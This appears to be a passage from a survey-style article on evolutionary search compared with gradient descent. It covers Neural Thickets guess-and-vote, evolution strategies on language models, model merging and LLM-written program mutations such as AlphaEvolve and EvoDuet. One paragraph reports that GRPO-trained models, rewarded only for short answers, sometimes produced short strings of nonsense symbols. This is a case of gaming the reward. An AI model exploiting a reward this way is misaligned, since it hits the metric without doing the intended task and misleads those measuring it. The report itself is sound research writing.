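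Lion has not become the standard choice. MosaicML used it for its 2023 language model MPT-7B, but Meta trained Llama 3 with a variant of Adam, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, a newer, human-designed optimiser. Zhao and colleagues also chose a variant of Adam for their shared recipe in 2026. Developers of language models have little reason to switch to an optimiser that is only about as good as Adam on those models.

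### Gradients in the outer loop

In all these projects, evolution is the outer loop and gradient descent the inner one. Gradient descent can do both jobs if the choices in the outer loop are represented as adjustable numbers. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) applied this approach, used earlier in DARTS, to the Transformer. One search cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer, and took 874 times fewer training steps. The resulting network did slightly better in three of four runs. These results are roughly what Nesterov's theory predicts. However, all the options must fit in memory together, and the search converges less well when there are too many.

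The most ambitious example so far is a learning rule. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) replaces the hand-written rule of a reinforcement learning agent with a neural network. The network receives the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learn with the same rule in different games. An outer loop then estimates how a small change to the rule's weights would have altered the rewards the agents earned after several updates, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

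A rule learned on 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games. It also beat leading hand-designed methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to learn it, which is more relevant to reuse. A second rule, learned in 103 environments, generalized even better, as the theory of diverse source tasks would predict. The researchers estimate that learning the first rule took about as much experience as three ordinary experiments on the Atari games.

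That is better evidence of reusable structure than any of the evolved designs provide, since the test tasks differed more from the training ones. It does not show that gradients find better rules than evolution, because nobody ran an evolutionary search on the same games with the same amount of computation. The gradient also has to pass back through the agent's learning, which is practical only over a short stretch. An evolution strategy could score an agent after its full training, but the signal would be much noisier.

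A search procedure can itself be transferred between tasks. In *Task Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning-Based NAS Agents Through Transfer Learning*, Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets (2024) trained agents to improve a network's design one change at a time. Training such an agent can take dozens or even hundreds of GPU-hours for each new task. They trained each agent on one of four image tasks, such as recognising objects or the layout of a room, then transferred it to the others. The earlier training improved the final result on all but one task and shortened the later training considerably.

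### The searches that nobody published

Groups rarely publish a search that found nothing, so the published record overstates how often searches succeed. It also understates the computation behind the successes. The figure of 3,150 GPU-days covers one search, but Real and colleagues ran the search five times, using about 15,750 GPU-days in addition to the trial runs to choose settings. Li and Talwalkar found that none of 12 papers introducing new search methods at leading conferences gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best design, apparently from a single search.

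*Lights and Shadows in Evolutionary Deep Learning* (Martinez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about 160 works and also found poor methods. It reports that gradient descent stayed dominant for training weights because most researchers thought the enormous computation needed to evolve them outweighed any gain.

More complete records would help, and so would a better unit of measurement. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how many times more computation random search would need to match a new method. A figure of 300 would show that the search method contributed substantially to the result, while a figure near 1 would mean that the result came mainly from the design of the search space.

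## Evolutionary search that starts from a pre-trained model

The architecture searches trained every candidate from random weights. An evolutionary search can also start from a pre-trained network and vary its weights, combine it with other networks, or use it to write the next generation of candidates. These hybrids help show how much each method contributes. If almost any search succeeds from pre-trained weights, then pre-training supplied most of the structure. A good search contributes something of its own if it does much better than the pre-trained model and a crude search can.

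### Random guessing near pre-trained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried about the crudest search there is. They added random noise to all the weights of a language model and checked whether the noisy copy did better on a task. They call the chance of success the solution density:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of pre-trained weights, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $s$ is the score on the task, and $m$ is the required improvement. If the density is one in a thousand, 5,000 guesses will produce about five better models, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. If the density is one in a billion, the chance of finding any is one in 200,000.

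For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the density rises steadily with size. Among 500 noisy copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights, 8% matched or beat the original on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 132 from 4, 8 and 25. Almost none did on the school math problems of GSM8K. With 32 billion weights, the figures were 60% on Countdown and 64% on GSM8K. The good copies were mostly specialists, since noise that helped on one task tended to hurt on others.

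Gan and Isola then turned this into a training method.

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with its own random noise.
2. Score every copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. Let all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

This method varies and selects copies as an evolutionary search does, but for only one generation, so no copy inherits anything from another. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, related to PPO, that scores several answers to a question against each other. All the training methods used about the same amount of computation.

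| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | Guess and vote | ES and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

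Guess-and-vote did well on every model except the smallest, but it used 50 answers to each question, while PPO, GRPO and plain ES used one. On GSM8K, ES with a vote over 50 answers beat guess-and-vote on all six models that Gan and Isola tested.

The method needs pre-training. With untrained weights, its score stayed near zero at every model size. It also gained nothing on a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests one reason pre-training matters. They tested whether noisy copies of a small network could continue a straight line. Without pre-training, none came close. After the network was pre-trained to continue a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. After pre-training on lines alone, the network was already right and noise could not improve it. Variety in the source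 data therefore seems to matter here, as it does in the theory of transfer.

Gan and Isola say that their gains flatten as models and the number of guesses grow, so guessing may be unable to teach a model dramatically new skills. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out stories and images. They could avoid most of the extra computation needed for 50 answers by fine-tuning one model on the answers of the best 50 models. This raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for voting.

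### Better reasoning, better formatting or more votes

A noisy copy can score higher without being better at mathematics. A strict checker for GSM8K accepts an answer only if it follows a particular tag, so a model that solves the problem but forgets the tag gets no credit. Gan and Isola broke down guess-and-vote's score of 86.7% for the Qwen model with 3 billion weights. Problems that the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format contributed 19.0 points, and problems that it had got wrong contributed 12.3. Guess-and-vote lost 0.7 points on problems that the original had answered correctly.

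These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker. In the main comparison it scores 79.8%, presumably because the checker or settings were more lenient, and the gain there is only about 7 points. So the size of the improvement depends a good deal on how the answers are marked.

Voting can also raise a score when none of the voters is better than the original. If 20 of 50 copies give the right answer and the other 30 each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote. This may have happened with the smallest Qwen model. Almost none of its noisy copies matched the original's score on GSM8K, yet voting raised the score from 39.9% to 54.1%.

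Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested how much of the gain depends on changing the weights. They reproduced the original gains, then added noise to the model's output instead of its weights. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number to each token's score, so one copy might always lean slightly towards "therefore" and another away from it. They selected the 50 best copies and took a vote among their answers, as before. For comparison, they also took a vote among 50 answers randomly sampled from the original model, with no selection.

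The table shows accuracy in per cent for OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain harder mathematics problems, and MBPP contains programming tasks.

| Task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise on the output scores | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
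| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

This comparison used 5,000 guesses for noise in the weights but only 1,000 for noise on the output scores. With 5,000 guesses each, the two methods did equally well, within statistical error, on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues explain that they behave alike because small noise in the weights acts mainly by shifting the output scores. A simple linear estimate of those shifts reproduced about 90% of the token choices that the noise changed.

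The ordinary-sampling column is the strongest evidence against the idea that experts surround the pre-trained weights. Gan and Isola had also tested voting without selection, and reported only 66.8% for this model on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% with a standard sampling setting. If the 92.1% figure is right, voting explains the whole gain on that task. Selection still helped weaker models, whose samples are too unreliable for voting to correct.

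Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near the weights, and might show up in models larger than the 7-billion-weight ones they tested. Other follow-ups also had mixed results. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, searched for better models along a few fixed directions instead of all of them, using a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and four windows of Countdown problems. The restricted search beat the full one on two windows and lost on the other two, and the outcome depended on the method for selecting candidates. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, repeated the guessing on GSM8K with 18 models and 300 guesses per model. For 12 of the models, they found copies that still beat the original on new questions. On average, only about a fifth of the 20 copies that had looked best did so.

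### Evolution strategies on whole language models

An evolution strategy goes further than guessing because each round starts from the result of the last. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights with 30 noisy copies per round, whereas Salimans and colleagues used about 10,000 for networks with a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores in each round to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If three copies score 10%, 20% and 30%, their rescaled scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the model moves towards the best copy's noise and away from the worst copy's noise by equal amounts.

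Qiu and colleagues suspect that so few copies are enough because only a small number of directions matter near a pre-trained model, which would fit Nesterov's theory. Their method reached the Countdown scores of PPO and GRPO with less than a fifth of the training examples in most cases.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uncertain because papers report very different scores for the same reinforcement learning methods. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues report 42.8% for PPO and up to 51.3% for GRPO on Countdown, while Gan and Isola report about 10% for both, no better than the original model. The ES scores agree closely, at 61.2% and 60.3%, though Gan worked on both papers. Reinforcement learning evidently depends heavily on its settings, so a higher score for ES means little until somebody tunes both methods with equal care.

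In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for answers as short as a reference answer, whether or not they were correct. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. ES never did, even with no such penalty. The researchers attribute this to ES rewarding a whole neighbourhood of weights. A trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights scores badly on average across the noisy copies, so the search is less likely to settle on it.

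The guessing method can also run over generations. In July 2026, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* described a loop that guesses, keeps the best copies, fine-tunes one model on their answers and then guesses again around the new model. After four rounds, a single OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights scored 92.9% on GSM8K, while ES with the same amount of computation levelled off just below 89%. Inheritance between generations therefore improved on a single round of guessing. But gradient descent does the fine-tuning in each round, so evolution alone did not produce this result.

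### Crossing and merging models

Evolution can also combine parents, which gradient descent cannot do. Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2024) tested this in *How Well Can a Genetic Algorithm Fine-tune Transformer Encoders?*, using small transformers of about 9.5 million weights. They pre-trained some on Wikipedia and others on news text. A genetic algorithm then evolved a population of 20 for 100 generations to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Each child's weights were a weighted blend of its two parents' weights.

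The bred models reached only 57–60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same networks fine-tuned with Adam reached 75–88% in a thirtieth of the time or less. But mixing the two kinds of parent raised the genetic algorithm's score by an average of 1.65 points over using one kind, while pre-training a single network on both texts and fine-tuning it with Adam gained only 0.55 points. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues conclude that the genetic algorithm makes better use of two sources, though they warn that the Adam-trained networks may have been close to the best such small models can do.

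A more serious problem with the 1.65-point gain is that it compares the best of four mixed populations with a single unmixed one, and the best of four tends to look good by luck. Averaging all four mixed populations gives a gain of about 0.6 points, almost the same as Adam's.

A likely reason for the poor scores is that the parents did not descend from the same pre-trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues could average networks successfully when the networks shared that origin. In *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Akiba, Shing and colleagues merged three models that all descended from Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. One was a Japanese-speaking language model, and the other two were fine-tuned for mathematics.

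"Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes" uses CMA-ES to evolve how strongly each parent model contributes to each layer of a merged model, without evolving individual weights. A second version evolves the path that an input takes through layers from different parents. Candidates are scored by their accuracy on school mathematics problems in Japanese. The best merged models solved more than half of a separate set of such problems, while none of the three parents solved more than 30%.

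Nobody trained the merged model on Japanese mathematics, so this is a case of selection combining skills from different source tasks. However, an answer counted only if its working was in Japanese, which the mathematics models were unlikely to produce, so part of the gain may resemble the formatting gains on GSM8K. All of the skills came from pre-training and fine-tuning, and evolution found a short list of numbers for combining them.

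### Language models that write the mutations

Evolutionary search over programs, such as the search that found the optimiser Lion, changes code at random, and most random changes break it. Since about 2023, researchers have let a language model propose the changes instead. *EvoMaestro* (2026) traces this approach to FunSearch, a system that found new mathematical constructions, and describes AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, as a scaled-up version of FunSearch.

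1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically.
2. The system picks a parent from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others that scored well.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The store keeps good programs and also some that differ from the rest, and the loop returns to step 2.

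The language model's weights stay the same throughout. All of the learning during a run is in the growing store of programs.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that, when each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice, but with {1, 4} and {2, 3} every difference occurs once. For large $n$, the lowest possible count is some fraction of $n$, and a good split gives an upper limit on that fraction. AlphaEvolve lowered this limit from 0.380927 to 0.380924. By September 2026 other work had lowered it to 0.380868, and a system called EvoDuet then reached 0.380859.

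Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) noticed that evolutionary searches stall when they need a fact or method that the language model cannot supply, so *EvoDuet* adds web search. In each round, the model lists the missing information it needs, then decides whether to search the web, reuse stored documents or continue without documents. It ranks the documents it finds by predicting the score of a program built on each.

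In the Erdős run, the model first evolved solutions of its own, then found a construction that others had published online and refined it to set the record. Such direct reuse occurred in only 6 of 82 runs with GPT-5.6-Luna. In 55 runs, the model instead took a method from a document and applied it to its own program. For example, one quantum computing task is to run a circuit with as few swaps of neighbouring quantum bits as possible. The model used routing principles from the literature to prioritise the operations that come up soonest. Its best program needed 14,835 swaps, against 15,186 for the previous best.

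The count of 55 includes every run in which the model applied a borrowed method at any point, so it does not show how often the method remained in the final program. Jeong and colleagues also found 29 runs in which a document that the model expected to help led to a much worse program. They conclude that only the evaluator's score can confirm a predicted gain, and that the programs need independent checks before anyone uses them in other settings.

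The programs from such searches are not always reusable either. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) evolved a routine that improves a solution by repeatedly destroying and rebuilding part of it, then applied the routine to a different problem. With 1,000 iterations, it did worse than a routine evolved for that problem in three of four versions, by 17% to 68%, and better in the fourth, by 13%. It also ran faster, often by more than 40%. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) started a new search with either the final code of an earlier search or a written account of the lessons from it. Neither always beat starting from scratch, but the written account adapted better in most cases. Language models seem to find written lessons easier to apply to a new problem than finished code.

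### How much is left for the search to find

One way to compare the two contributions is by how much information each contains. Anyone with the same pre-trained model and random number generator could rebuild Gan and Isola's 50 voters from a list of which copies to keep. There are about 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 50 copies from 5,000, so the list takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Guess-and-vote can therefore supply almost no structure of its own, however much it raises a score.

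Gröger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by fine-tuning. They compared LoRA, a common kind of adapter, with a simpler method that adds a single trained list of numbers to the model's internal values at each layer. The list is the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original model. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the simpler method raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA raised it to 74.5%, with about 200 times as many trained numbers in one typical model.

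They also tested copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its pre-training to see when this capacity appears. After 9 billion tokens, the constant raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, neither method did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on about 105 billion tokens. So a small adjustment could bring out a skill only after pre-training had built it.

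Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary letter code and an arbitrary table of word pairs, neither of which could have been in the pre-training text. The models could already use a table, but they had to learn its contents during fine-tuning. A search that only selects among small random changes has little room to store such a table.

Evolutionary search adds the most when it searches over programs. Using the same evolutionary loop without web search, GPT-5.6-Luna closed an average of 74% of the gap between the starting program and the best known one over 21 tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 61%. Adding EvoDuet's web search raised these figures to 78% and 82%. But it made Qwen3.5, a much smaller model with 9 billion weights, 14 points worse. In about a quarter of the Qwen3.5 edits that Jeong and colleagues sampled, the model had left out the borrowed method or implemented it incorrectly.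 Web search therefore helped only the models that could already understand the methods it found.

Pre-training also makes each step of this search far more productive than blind mutation. When GPT-5.6-Luna worked without documents, 52% of its edits improved on the parent program. The model could not tell in advance which edits would help, so the evaluator had to run every program. The evaluator's scores are information that was in no training text, and a long run can accumulate many small gains in one program. The eleven best EvoDuet runs cost an average of $46 each, excluding the cost of pre-training the model that wrote the programs.
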